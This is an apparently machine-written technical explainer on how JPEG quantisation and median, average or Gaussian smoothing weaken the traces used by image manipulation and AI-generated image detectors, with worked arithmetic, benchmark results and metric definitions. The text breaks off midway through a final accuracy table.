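# How JPEG Compression and Prior Smoothing Affect Image and Video Manipulation Detectors, and How Robustness Is Measured

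## What manipulation detectors look for and what JPEG does to an image

A manipulation detector is a trained model that scores whether someone has edited an image or video, swapped a face in it or generated it with AI. Many detectors rely on traces, which are pixel or frequency patterns that a camera, an edit or a generator leaves behind, usually too faint for a person to notice. Lossy compression makes files smaller by discarding faint detail, and smoothing filters remove much the same detail, so either can weaken the traces while the picture still looks fine. How far a detector's accuracy then falls depends on the kind of evidence it uses, the strength of the compression and, to a surprising degree, the design of the test.

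Images downloaded from the internet have almost always been processed in some way, as VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection*. JPEG, a lossy format in use since 1992, appears on 70.7% of websites according to W3Techs (2026), though this figure doesn't measure its share of images. For *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected 9,646 online copies of 162 source images, many of them viral. About half the copies were cropped. Most of the JPEG copies had a quality factor (QF) between about 70 and 95. QF is the encoder's setting from 1 to 100, and lower values mean more loss.

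The same researchers then simulated reposting by putting 1,100 images through up to five rounds of random cropping, resizing and compression. With each round, the detectors' scores for real and fake images overlapped more. According to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of images in circulation, many standard tests still use clean generator output, so their results may not carry over to compressed or screenshotted copies.

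### Four detection tasks

Manipulation detection means deciding whether an image has been edited, and localisation means labelling each pixel as altered or not. The classic edits are splicing (pasting in part of another image), copy-move (duplicating part of the same image) and inpainting (filling a region with new content). Older methods handled one type of edit at a time, while recent networks often both detect and localise edits, as *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes.

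Face-swap detectors look for photographs and videos in which one person's face replaces another's. Typical evidence includes poor blending where the new face meets skin or hair, and odd geometry in the teeth and lips. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists both among the traces of generation.

In an edited photograph, a detector can compare the suspicious part with untouched areas. A fully AI-generated image has no untouched areas, so the detector has to rely on some general difference between generated images and photographs. Compression can hide either kind of difference or create a false one.

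### Residuals, compression traces and pretrained features

Brightness that changes slowly across an image, as in a clear sky, is low-frequency content. Changes from one pixel to the next are high-frequency content, which contains much of the evidence that older forensic methods use. The usual way to isolate high-frequency content is to subtract a smoothed or denoised copy, F(I), from the image I. The residual, I − F(I), contains sensor noise, fine texture and any small irregularities that an edit introduced.

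Three smoothing filters are common in this field. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a small window around it. An average filter uses the mean of those pixels. A Gaussian filter uses a mean that gives nearer pixels more weight, following a bell curve whose width sets the strength of the blur.

Berthet and Dugelay report in *A review of data preprocessing modules in digital image forensics methods* that an ordinary network trained directly on pixels learns the content of the pictures and does poorly at finding forgeries. Designers therefore suppress the content first. Some compute median-filter residuals, and others apply high-pass filters, which respond only to rapid change. One popular set of 30 such filters comes from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images. A third approach fixes the weight on the central pixel at −1 in the network's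 first layer and makes the weights on its neighbours sum to 1. The output is then the error in predicting a pixel from its surroundings, which is zero wherever the image is flat.

Cameras leave a high-frequency pattern when they record a single colour at each pixel and interpolate the other two. Generators leave another, since their upsampling tends to produce regular peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. A residual is what the filter F removes, so ordinary noise reduction or blur applied to a picture can remove much of this evidence before JPEG compression causes its own losses.

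JPEG leaves its own traces. It processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the edges of these blocks form a faint grid that shows the image was compressed. It also changes the statistics of the stored values in ways that depend on how many times the file was saved. Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* that almost nobody could count those saves by eye, even in a very high-quality image.

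Compression-based manipulation detectors assume that an unedited photograph has the same compression history throughout. A pasted region may not line up with the JPEG block grid in the rest of the image. Error level analysis, another such method, saves the image again and measures how much each area changes, on the theory that areas saved fewer times before will change more.

The assumption can fail on unedited files. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested localisation on several standard image sets. One of them, NIST16, had grid patterns that resemble the borders of an edit, which they attributed to JPEG compression. Their best model reached a pixel-level F1 of 0.636 on NIST16 and 0.941 on the uncompressed Columbia set (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better). The two sets also contain different kinds of edit, so compression probably does not account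 for the whole gap.

The third kind of evidence comes from large vision models trained on huge general image collections. Researchers freeze such a model's weights, or adapt them lightly, and train a small classifier on its output. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, did this with DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels. They trained on 162,000 images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and as many real images. The largest version averaged an AUC (defined below) of 98.8 out of 100 across ten generators, nine of them absent from training.

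These features, often called semantic, respond to more than whether a scene makes sense. Cozzolino and colleagues used a diffusion model to convert real photographs partway to noise and then regenerate them. The copies showed the same scenes as the originals, but the further the photographs had been converted to noise, the more the detector's score moved towards "fake". By swapping frequency bands between images, they found that the useful cues were mainly at low to middle frequencies. JPEG alters these frequencies less than high ones, which would explain why balanced accuracy stayed fairly stable in their tests even at QF 55.

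*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) offers a second explanation, described only as plausible, that DINOv3's pretraining teaches it to give similar outputs for scaled and blurred views of the same picture. This is compatible with the first explanation. In the experiments of Cozzolino and colleagues, strong blur and strong noise still caused such detectors to miss many fakes.

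### JPEG step by step

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It then usually reduces the resolution of the colour channels, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. By default, the widely used open-source library libjpeg keeps one value per colour channel for every 2 by 2 square of pixels (see *jcparam.c* in libjpeg-turbo), which removes three quarters of the colour samples before the main compression begins.

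Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 so that they centre on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). For a block with values f(x, y), the transform is:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 when its argument is 0 and 1 otherwise. The transform produces 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern in the block. F(0, 0) is proportional to the block's average brightness. F(7, 7) measures the finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel in both directions. Running the transform backwards returns the original block, apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

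The encoder next divides each coefficient by a whole number, its quantisation step, and loses information by rounding the result to the nearest integer. A table holds the 64 steps, which are generally larger for higher frequencies. The encoder then packs the integers into the file without further loss.

To open the file, a decoder unpacks the integers, multiplies each by its step, reverses the transform, adds 128, enlarges the colour channels and converts back to red, green and blue. The multiplication cannot restore what rounding removed, so the error in a coefficient can be as large as half its step, and any coefficient smaller than half a step comes back as zero.

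### From quality factor to quantisation step

CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the JPEG standard, prescribes no default tables, so the same quality factor can mean different steps in different software. The libjpeg rule is the most common reference point. It starts from sample tables printed in an annex to the standard and scales them. For a quality factor QF, the scale S is:

- S = 5000/QF, rounded down, when QF is below 50
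- S = 200 − 2QF when QF is 50 or more

The step for each table entry T is then (T × S + 50)/100, rounded down, with a minimum of 1 and, in ordinary baseline files, a maximum of 255.

In the brightness table, the first entry, for the block average, is 16, and the last, for the finest pattern, is 99. At QF 75, the library's default, S is 50. The first step is then (16 × 50 + 50)/100 = 8.5, rounded down to 8, and the last is (99 × 50 + 50)/100 = 50. The table below gives the steps at several settings and shows what happens to a coefficient of 22 in each position.

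| QF | S | Step for T = 16 | 22 comes back as | Step for T = 99 | 22 comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 3 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| 75 | 50 | 8 | 24 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 16 | 99 | 0 |
| 30 | 166 | 27 | 27 | 164 | 0 |

At QF 75 the low-frequency coefficient is off by 2, and the high-frequency one is zero. Step sizes are far from linear in QF. Going from QF 95 to QF 75 multiplies the last quantisation step by five, while going from 75 to 50 only about doubles it. At QF 100 every step is 1, so JPEG still rounds coefficients to whole numbers. Colour loses more detail than brightness, since 51 of the 64 entries in the colour table are 99.

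The same arithmetic explains the statistical traces of repeated saving. Take a coefficient with T = 16, saved at QF 75 and then at QF 90, with steps of 8 and then 3. After the first save, its value can only be a multiple of 8, such as 0, 8, 16 or 24. Dividing these by 3 and rounding gives 0, 3, 5 and 8. The levels 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 never occur, so a histogram of this coefficient over the whole image has gaps. If the first save was at QF 95 and the second at QF 90, the steps are 2 and 3. Each odd level then collects two earlier values and each even level collects one, so the histogram has alternating peaks and valleys. Berthet and Dugelay give the general rule that gaps appear when the second quality factor is higher than the first, and peaks and valleys appear when it is lower. In real files the pattern is less clear, because the decoder also rounds pixels to whole numbers between the two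 saves.

### Thresholds and metrics

A detector gives each image a score and labels the image fake if the score is above a threshold. Accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. For example, a detector that labels every image real is 90% accurate on a set of 900 real images and 100 fakes.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on fakes (the true positive rate) and the accuracy on real images (the true negative rate) at one fixed threshold. The detector in the example scores 0% on fakes and 100% on real images, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

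AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though some authors multiply the value by 100.

AUC and balanced accuracy can differ sharply on compressed images. Suppose a detector gives three fakes scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and three real images scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, AUC is 1 and balanced accuracy is 100%. Now suppose compression halves every score. The fakes still rank above the real images, so AUC remains 1, but all six scores are below the threshold, so the detector misses every fake and balanced accuracy drops to 50%. Someone who reads only the AUC would wrongly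 conclude that compression did no harm.

Localisation needs a pixel-level metric, commonly F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of altered pixels correctly marked, FP the number of untouched pixels wrongly marked, and FN the number of altered pixels missed. Many studies, including that of Yu and colleagues, compute F1 only on images that contain an edit, so the score does not measure how often a method marks regions in an untouched photograph. VidalMata and colleagues found this error to be more common than one would hope.

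## How JPEG quantisation weakens manipulation traces

Suppose a generator's upsampling leaves a faint checkerboard in a flat part of an image, with alternate pixels 2 grey levels above and 2 below their surroundings. Because the pattern alternates from pixel to pixel in both directions, most of it ends up in F(7, 7), a coefficient with a large quantisation step.

### One checkerboard at several quality factors

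The checkerboard has values f(x, y) = 2 × (−1)^(x + y). The double sum in the DCT splits into one sum over x and one over y, and for F(7, 7) each comes to 5.126. This gives:

F(7, 7) = ¼ × 2 × 5.126² ≈ 13.1

This coefficient contains about two thirds of the pattern's energy (the sum of the squared coefficients). Fifteen others contain the rest, and none is larger than 4.6. The table shows how quantisation affects the value of 13.1.

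| QF | Step for F(7, 7) | 13.1 divided by the step | Comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 1.31 | 10 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.66 | 20 |
| 87 | 26 | 0.505 | 26 |
| 86 | 28 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 85 | 30 | 0.44 | 0 |

The loss is abrupt. From QF 87 to QF 86 the step grows only from 26 to 28, but the coefficient goes from twice its true size to zero. A coefficient survives only if its original size is at least half the step, so stronger patterns survive at lower quality factors. A checkerboard of ±1 grey level disappears at QF 93, while one of ±3 survives down to QF 81. Smoothing the image before saving it shrinks the coefficient, so the pattern disappears at a higher quality factor.

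Quantisation also distorts the traces that survive it. At QF 90, only F(7, 7) remains, and it grows from 13.1 to 20. In the decoded pixels, this produces a checkerboard of about ±5 in the middle of each block that fades to almost nothing at the corners, whereas the original was equally strong everywhere. At QF 95, a few of the smaller coefficients nearly double while others drop to zero. A detector trained on clean checkerboards therefore has to recognise a different pattern that changes with the quality factor.

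Blocks in real images are rarely flat, and the scene also adds to the coefficient that holds the checkerboard. At QF 85 the checkerboard alone rounds to zero. If scene texture adds 5, the total of 18.1 rounds up to 30, while the texture alone would round to zero. The trace can therefore still affect some textured blocks after it has vanished from flat ones. This makes the loss more gradual over a whole image than in a single block, which is probably one reason a detector's accuracy often slopes downwards instead of dropping at one setting.

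A checkerboard that exists only in the colour channels disappears before quantisation begins, even at QF 100. Every 2 by 2 square contains two high and two low values, which cancel out when the encoder reduces the resolution of the colour channels.

### Block edges and rounded coefficients

JPEG also adds patterns to an image. Suppose a patch of sky brightens by one grey level every four pixels. In each block, the largest coefficient apart from the block average is about 3.6. The smallest step in the brightness table at QF 50 is 10, so the encoder rounds every coefficient except the average to zero. The average is stored in steps of 2 grey levels. Each 8 by 8 block therefore comes back completely flat, and the brightness jumps by 2 levels from one block to the next along the gradient.

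The edges between JPEG's 8×8-pixel blocks are high-frequency content, like the traces that residual-based detectors rely on. They can mask a weak trace by adding stronger variation on top of it. They can also imitate a trace, because a grid that repeats every eight pixels produces regular peaks in the frequency spectrum, and some of these can fall at the same frequencies as the peaks produced by upsampling by factors of two.

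Rounding can make a real and a generated block identical in the coefficient that matters for detection. For example, sensor noise might give F(7, 7) a value of 11 in one block of a photograph, while the block with the generated checkerboard has a value of 13.1. After compression, both values become 20 at QF 90 and zero at QF 85. The original difference is small, but before compression a detector could have combined such differences over thousands of blocks.

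### Detectors that measure residuals and texture

Detectors that measure fine texture depend most directly on the detail that quantisation removes. NPR (Neighboring Pixel Relationships), for example, measures how pixels relate to their immediate neighbours, because upsampling calculates new pixels from nearby ones and so leaves local regularities.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested NPR and four other detectors, using their published weights, on 6,109 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 5,986 real ones. All the images were full of text: commercial and academic posters, infographics, receipts, tables and app screenshots. NPR caught 81% of the fakes, while the other four caught between 8% and 17%. After the images were saved at QF 65, NPR caught almost no fakes in any of the six categories, although it had caught almost none of the fake tables before compression either. On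 a set with this mix, a detector that misses every fake can be at most 49.5% accurate.

This severe drop comes from a narrow test. Wang and colleagues tested only NPR under JPEG, and only at QF 65, so we don't know how much milder compression could be and still make it fail. The fakes were also lossless PNGs while some of the real images were JPEGs, so part of the drop could have come from NPR having learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of a real image.

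PatchCraft, another texture detector, measures correlations between pixels in high-texture and low-texture patches. Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, tried to make such detectors less dependent on the texture of their training images. During training, they gave the final layer extra features that describe the layout of the scene. An algorithm produces these features by repeatedly cutting the image into smaller rectangles, each time choosing the cut that most reduces the variation within the pieces. They removed the layout features before testing, so the detector differed from the original only in its weights. On GenImage, a standard benchmark with eight generators, PatchCraft's mean accuracy rose from 82.36% to 90.40%.

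When Haque and colleagues saved the GenImage test images at QF 95, the modified detector's advantage over plain PatchCraft grew from 8.04 points to 18.55. The plain detector therefore lost about 10 points more than the modified one, at a quality setting where most people would see no change in the picture. This is consistent with the checkerboard calculation, in which even a high quality factor alters the finest pattern.

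At QF 50 the order reversed, and the modified PatchCraft did worse than the plain one. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the edges between the 8 by 8 blocks. They think a detector trained to rely on scene structure is more easily misled by the false structure these edges create. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by adding block edges without the other effects of compression. With the same training method, AIDE, a detector that combines frequency analysis with features from a pretrained model, outperformed plain AIDE at every quality they tried.

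### Detectors that read JPEG coefficients

Some detectors use the integer coefficients stored in the JPEG file, either alongside the decoded pixels or instead of them. When someone pastes an object into a JPEG photograph and saves the result as a JPEG, the background has been quantised twice on the same grid. The object usually behaves as if it had been quantised only once, because even if it came from another JPEG, its old block grid has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the new one. Histograms of the background coefficients therefore have gaps or peaks that are missing from the object's histograms.

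Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, used this difference to mark edited regions. Their network, CAT-Net, has one branch for pixels and another for the brightness coefficients and their quantisation table. Ordinary image networks learn little from raw coefficients because they apply the same filter at every position, while neighbouring coefficients represent different frequencies. CAT-Net instead encodes each coefficient as 21 zeros and ones, with a single one marking its absolute value, capped at 20. The filters then compare coefficients of the same frequency in different blocks.

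Kwon and colleagues first tested CAT-Net's coefficient branch on a simpler task, deciding whether a file had been JPEG-compressed once or twice. Their data covered 1,120 quantisation tables. The branch reached 93.93% accuracy. Four networks given pixels and two given raw coefficients labelled every image as compressed once, which gave them 54.08%.

Kwon and colleagues then compared how well the two branches located edits. On GRIP, a set of copy-move edits with traces of earlier compression, the coefficient branch alone reached an F1 of 65.9 out of 100, against 9.5 for the pixel branch. On Columbia, which has no such traces, the pixel branch scored higher, with 94.3 against 71.9. These scores are generous because, for each image, they used whichever scored higher, the predicted mask or its inverse.

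A JPEG file contains only the quantisation table and integers from its latest save. A detector has to infer the earlier saves from patterns in those integers, and another save rewrites all of them. In the earlier example, a coefficient with a table entry of 16 is saved at QF 75 and then at QF 90. Its levels are 0, 3, 5 and 8, with gaps between them, and they decode to 0, 9, 15 and 24. If someone saves the file a third time at QF 50, where the step is 16, these values become levels 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the gaps disappear.

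Some unevenness remains, because certain quantisation levels still collect more earlier values than others. However, a coarse save also turns many more coefficients into zeros, which retain little information about earlier compression. The pasted object has also now been quantised twice on the current grid, so a detector can no longer look for the one region compressed only once.

A second JPEG save at the same quality as the first is hard to detect because it changes almost nothing. With a quantisation step of 8, for example, the first save leaves every coefficient at a multiple of 8, and dividing by 8 again gives the same integers. The few changes come from the decoder, which rounds pixel values and clips them to the range 0 to 255. The coefficient histogram of a background saved twice therefore looks much like that of an object saved once.

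*A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (Zhang, Li and Chang, 2023) includes 200 JPEG images for this case, each compressed at the same quality factor before and after splicing. On these images, CAT-Net's pixel-level F1 was 0.259, and its AUC for telling edited images from untouched ones was 0.534, barely better than guessing. The small size of the edits was another difficulty. They covered less than 1.5% of the image on average, and CAT-Net's F1 was even lower, at 0.194, on similarly small edits in uncompressed images.

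Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the evidence with a network that recompresses the image seven times and uses a map of the changes as an extra input. Each time an image is saved again at the same quality, fewer coefficients change, so a region that has been saved fewer times keeps changing for longer. The network reached an F1 of 0.442 and an AUC of 0.727 on the same set. Its image-level accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was still only 0.525, so the ranking had improved much more than the yes-or-no decisions.

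Kwon and colleagues also tested what happens when a whole edited image is JPEG-compressed again, as it might be on a social network. Across 24 combinations of six image sets and four quality factors, CAT-Net had the best F1 in 16 and the best average precision, which needs no fixed threshold, in 23. These rankings show that CAT-Net usually did better than the other detectors, but not how much accuracy it lost to the extra compression.

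In *AI-Based Compression*, Berthet and Dugelay ran CAT-Net on 50 images from CASIA v2, a set of spliced and copy-move edits, before and after another JPEG save. F1 fell from 0.79 on the original files to 0.35 at QF 50, 0.40 at QF 70 and 0.43 at QF 80. The drop depended little on the quality factor, as one would expect if the new save itself causes most of the loss by overwriting the older compression pattern.

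The sample was only fifty images, and the starting score of 0.79 is probably inflated because CAT-Net's training data included CASIA v2. Average precision fell from 0.94 without the extra save to 0.45 at QF 50, but was 0.96 at QF 70. The QF 70 result may be noise, or CAT-Net may still have ranked the altered pixels above the others while the fixed threshold no longer suited its scores.

Some newer localisation models, such as the DINOv3 models of Yu and colleagues, start from pretrained features. They therefore do not rely on compression history alone, but compression also causes problems for pretrained features.

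### Detectors built on pretrained features

Compression may weaken high-level features, although they are often claimed to be immune because a JPEG at QF 50 still shows the same scene. A detector has to tell a generated version of the scene from a photographed one, and that difference may be much fainter than the scene itself. The fairly stable results of Cozzolino and colleagues down to QF 55 do give the claim some support.

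In a broader comparison, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained 14 detectors for *DailyBench* on the same mix of real photographs and images from the generator Qwen-Image. They tested the detectors on about 92,000 images from seven recent generators, including a version of Qwen-Image, and an equal number of real photographs. They saved the test images at QF 90, 75 and 50 and measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which equals balanced accuracy because the two classes are the same size.

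The table gives their results, in per cent, for six of the detectors. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. FPD is Jiang and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | What it uses | No added JPEG | QF 90 | QF 75 | QF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 89.04 | 88.64 | 88.65 | 67.75 |
| AIDE | Frequency analysis and CLIP features | 76.56 | 77.74 | 77.65 | 69.77 |
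| ForgeLens | Frozen pretrained network, steered towards forgery cues | 76.46 | 83.73 | 70.31 | 54.91 |
| UniFD | CLIP features | 78.95 | 78.23 | 78.80 | 70.93 |
| DINO-Det | DINOv3 features | 92.58 | 93.22 | 90.77 | 82.51 |
| FPD | DINOv3 features | 95.99 | 95.93 | 95.24 | 88.73 |

The summary table in *DailyBench* lists 77.74 for NPR at QF 75, but the results for the seven generators average 88.65, the value shown above.

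Detectors that use pretrained features are not immune to JPEG compression. At QF 50, FPD lost about 7 points, UniFD 8 and DINO-Det 10. ForgeLens lost about 22, as much as NPR, and ended close to chance. The other four detectors in the table that use pretrained features, AIDE, UniFD, DINO-Det and FPD, lost little down to QF 75, and at QF 50 they lost less than half as much as NPR.

If the useful cues lie mainly at low and middle frequencies, as Cozzolino and colleagues found, the step sizes suggest why the damage appears only under heavier compression. The brightness coefficient F(4, 4), in the middle of the range, has a table entry of 68, which gives a step of 14 at QF 90, 34 at QF 75 and 68 at QF 50. The encoder therefore zeroes only magnitudes below 7 at QF 90 but everything below 34 at QF 50, where cues that had mostly survived begin to disappear. Jiang and colleagues did not measure this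 directly, but they attribute ForgeLens's large drop to a stronger dependence on low-level patterns. Pretrained networks can also respond to such patterns, and ForgeLens's training steers one towards traces of forgery.

ForgeLens's accuracy also rose by 7 points at QF 90, most likely because of its threshold. Without added compression, its average precision was 94.05 out of 100 but its accuracy was only 76.46, so it ranked the images well but its threshold was poorly placed. Light compression may have shifted the scores so that the same threshold separated real and fake images better. This is a guess, because Jiang and colleagues published only accuracy for the compressed images. Thresholds could also partly explain some of the losses at QF 50.

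Compression seems to hurt NPR less here than in the test by Wang and colleagues, where it missed nearly every fake at QF 65. But Jiang and colleagues had retrained it on newer images, and their accuracy figures count correct answers on real images as well as fakes. For the generator FLUX.1, NPR's accuracy at QF 50 was 52.28%. If it still recognised about 98% of the real photographs, as it did without compression, it would have caught fewer than 7% of the FLUX.1 fakes.

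The averages also hide large differences between generators. At QF 50, DINO-Det fell from 98.41% to 96.25% on images from Qwen-Image, the generator it was trained on, and from 88.60% to 75.37% on images from FLUX.2, which was not in its training data. FPD and B-Free, another of the 14 detectors, also lost little on Qwen-Image and much more on several generators outside their training data. Compression seems to do the most harm where the evidence was already weaker. The averages weight all seven generators equally, although two contributed fewer than 300 fakes each and the others 12,000 to 20,000 each.

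A detector can keep a stable score across quality factors and still perform worse than one that loses more. OmniAID, also among the 14, scored 73.58% without added compression and 73.37% at QF 50, the smallest loss of any detector. LOTA lost almost as little but scored only about 55% throughout. DINO-Det, despite its larger loss, was 9 points ahead of OmniAID at QF 50.

The kinds of detector are also hard to compare because Jiang and colleagues trained each detector with its designers' own code, so the detectors differ in their training methods as well as in the evidence they use. DINO-Det, for example, trains on blurred copies of images, which could help it withstand other losses of detail.

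The JPEG tests also covered only fully generated images. *DailyBench* has a second set of real photographs in which generators replaced or removed single objects. On that set, the same retrained detectors averaged between 52% and 63% balanced accuracy before any compression was added, so most were already too close to chance (50%) for JPEG to lower their accuracy much.

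## Median filtering and blur applied before compression

JPEG removes a pattern when the pattern is weak relative to the quantisation step. Blur weakens all equally fine patterns by the same factor, regardless of their strength. The effect of a median filter depends on the shape of the detail. Noise reduction in a camera or photo editor often smooths an image before it is saved as a JPEG, so detectors regularly receive images that have lost detail to both smoothing and compression.

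### One checkerboard, three filters

In the ±2 checkerboard from the previous section, a 3×3 average centred on a high pixel covers five high pixels and four low ones. Their values add up to 2, so their mean is 2/9. The filter therefore reduces the pattern's amplitude ninefold, and its main coefficient, F(7, 7), drops from 13.1 to 1.46. At QF 98 the step for this coefficient is 4, so 1.46 is quantized to zero. Without the filter, the coefficient survived down to QF 87.

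A 3×3 median over the same nine pixels leaves the centre pixel unchanged, because five of the nine, including the centre, are high. A 5×5 median also leaves it unchanged, because 13 of the 25 pixels have the centre's value.

A 3×3 median filter removes an isolated bright pixel, while a 3×3 average spreads it out. If the pixel is 9 levels brighter than a flat background, every window that contains it also contains eight background pixels, so the median equals the background value. The average instead produces a 3×3 patch that is 1 level brighter than the background. The median also removes a line one pixel wide, since the line fills only three of the nine positions in a window. A straight edge between two regions stays sharp under the median but becomes a ramp under the average.

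Perfect checkerboards on a flat background are rare in real images. Suppose the brightness also rises by 1 grey level per pixel from left to right. The five high pixels in a window no longer all have the same value, and the median is the lowest of them, which is 1 level above the local background instead of 2. Low pixels end up 1 level below it, so the pattern shrinks by half. A rise of 2 levels per pixel erases it. Random noise also weakens the pattern by spreading out the five values. A median filter therefore weakens the trace by different amounts across an image, while an averaging filter shrinks the checkerboard by the same factor everywhere.

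The table shows how much of the checkerboard remains after each filter and the highest quality factor at which JPEG then rounds F(7, 7) to zero. The Gaussian filters use a 5×5 window, and σ is the width of the bell curve in pixels.

| Filter before saving | Pattern left (grey levels) | F(7, 7) | Zero from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±2 | 13.1 | QF 86 down |
| 3×3 median, flat background | ±2 | 13.1 | QF 86 down |
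| 3×3 median, background rising 1 level per pixel | ±1 | 6.6 | QF 93 down |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | ±0.66 | 4.3 | QF 95 down |
| 3×3 average | ±0.22 | 1.46 | QF 98 down |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | ±0.001 | 0.007 | Every QF |

These figures assume that the filtered values reach the encoder unrounded. Most software first rounds pixels to whole grey levels. On a flat background, this would erase the ±0.22 pattern before compression and turn ±0.66 into ±1.

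The same arithmetic applies inside detectors that use median-filter residuals. In a flat region, median filtering leaves a perfect checkerboard unchanged, so the residual is zero and contains no evidence of the pattern, even in an untouched file. An average-filter residual would keep ±1.78 of the checkerboard's ±2.

### Why the order matters

Smoothing an image before JPEG compression gives a different result from smoothing it afterward, because order matters for both median filtering and JPEG's rounding step. Two averaging filters, by contrast, give the same result in either order, apart from rounding.

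The last operation largely determines how strong the block grid is in the final image. In the earlier sky example, JPEG at QF 50 turned a gentle gradient into jumps of 2 grey levels between blocks. If a 3×3 average is applied before the save, the gradient passes through it almost unaltered, and JPEG still produces the full jumps of 2. If the average is applied after the save, the two pixels that meet at a block border change from 0 and 2 to 0.67 and 1.33. Both round to 1, so the single jump of 2 becomes two jumps of 1. A 3×3 median after the save leaves a straight border unchanged, because six of the nine pixels in the window are on the centre pixel's side.

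The order in which two filters are applied also makes a measurable difference. Niu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *TMFNet*, measured the correlation between color channels in photographs. For red and green, the mean was 0.945 in the originals, 0.901 after a median filter followed by Gaussian blur, and 0.896 after the blur followed by the median. For green and blue, the figures were 0.896, 0.863 and 0.880. These gaps are small, but a network trained on uncompressed patches distinguished the two orders more than 99% of the time.

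A robustness test should therefore state whether smoothing or compression came first. Many benchmark photographs are already JPEGs, so a test that blurs them and passes the result straight to the detector measures the effect of compression followed by smoothing. Testing smoothing before compression requires saving the blurred image as a JPEG again, and this final compression affects both the remaining evidence of manipulation and the traces left by the filter.

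### How compression hides the filter

Smoothing filters leave traces that researchers have built detectors to find. These detectors help reconstruct an image's history, but a positive result is not evidence of manipulation, since ordinary noise reduction can leave the same traces.

Median filtering leaves a trace because neighbouring windows overlap. Two neighbouring 3×3 windows share six of their nine pixels, so they often have the same median. In pure random noise, about 21% of neighbouring output pixel pairs take their value from the same input pixel. A median-filtered image therefore contains short runs of identical values that are rare in unfiltered photographs. A 3×3 average filter instead leaves a gap in the frequency spectrum. It removes any pattern of vertical stripes that repeats every three pixels, because each window covers exactly one full cycle.

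JPEG weakens both traces. At high quality factors, rounding errors shift pixels slightly, so neighbours that were identical become different and the gap in the spectrum partly fills in. At low quality factors, unfiltered images begin to look filtered because JPEG gives them long runs of identical values and removes much of their high-frequency content.

Kirchner and Fridrich (2010) addressed the problem early, in *On detection of median filtering in digital images*. A later paper, *Blind detection of median filtering in digital images*, uses differences between pixels to distinguish median-filtered images from untouched and average-filtered ones. It reports significant gains over earlier methods for low-resolution images and for strong JPEG compression after the filter. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach in the Discrete Cosine Transform Domain*, trained a network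 that learns which DCT frequencies median filtering affects most. They also report their clearest gains at low resolution and under heavy compression, which suggests that these conditions had remained difficult.

Bayar and Stamm built a more general network on the prediction-error layer described earlier. Other researchers call it MISLnet and often use it for comparison. Niu and colleagues retrained it alongside their own network, so their results show how lower quality factors affect both.

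### Operation chains and TMFNet

An operation chain is the ordered list of edits made to an image. Niu and colleagues treated recovering this chain as a classification problem. With three operations (median filtering, Gaussian blur and resampling, which means resizing), at most two steps, and no repeats, there are ten possible chains: one with no operation, three with a single operation and six ordered pairs, so a random guess is right 10% of the time.

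TMFNet has two branches. One processes the colour pixels and avoids pooling in its early layers, because pooling averages neighbouring values and would smooth away the evidence. The other analyses a residual made with three fixed 5×5 filters that combine the colour channels. In a test limited to blur and median filtering, the pixel branch alone reached 88.87%, the residual branch alone 96.41%, and the two together 99.02%.

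For the main test, Niu and colleagues cut 1,000 high-resolution photographs into about 32,000 patches of 512 by 512 pixels and processed each patch in all ten ways. They used a 5×5 median filter, Gaussian blur with σ = 1.1 and 1.5× enlargement. TMFNet correctly identified the processing chain for 99.44% of colour patches. When the filter strengths varied at random, TMFNet's accuracy fell to 96.27% and MISLnet's to 88.07%.

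MISLnet's mistakes show how a later operation hides an earlier one. It reached 94.40% accuracy on greyscale patches processed at fixed strengths. Among its most common errors, it labelled 12.2% of blurred patches as resized and then blurred, and 10.5% of patches that had been resized and then median-filtered as blurred and then median-filtered. Nearly three quarters of all its wrong answers still had the correct last operation, compared with about 22% if the errors had been spread evenly over the wrong chains of operations.

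After processing, Niu and colleagues saved the 256 by 256 pixel patches as JPEGs at five quality factors, and they trained the networks on compressed patches before testing them. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| QF | MISLnet | TMFNet |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91.68 | 98.36 |
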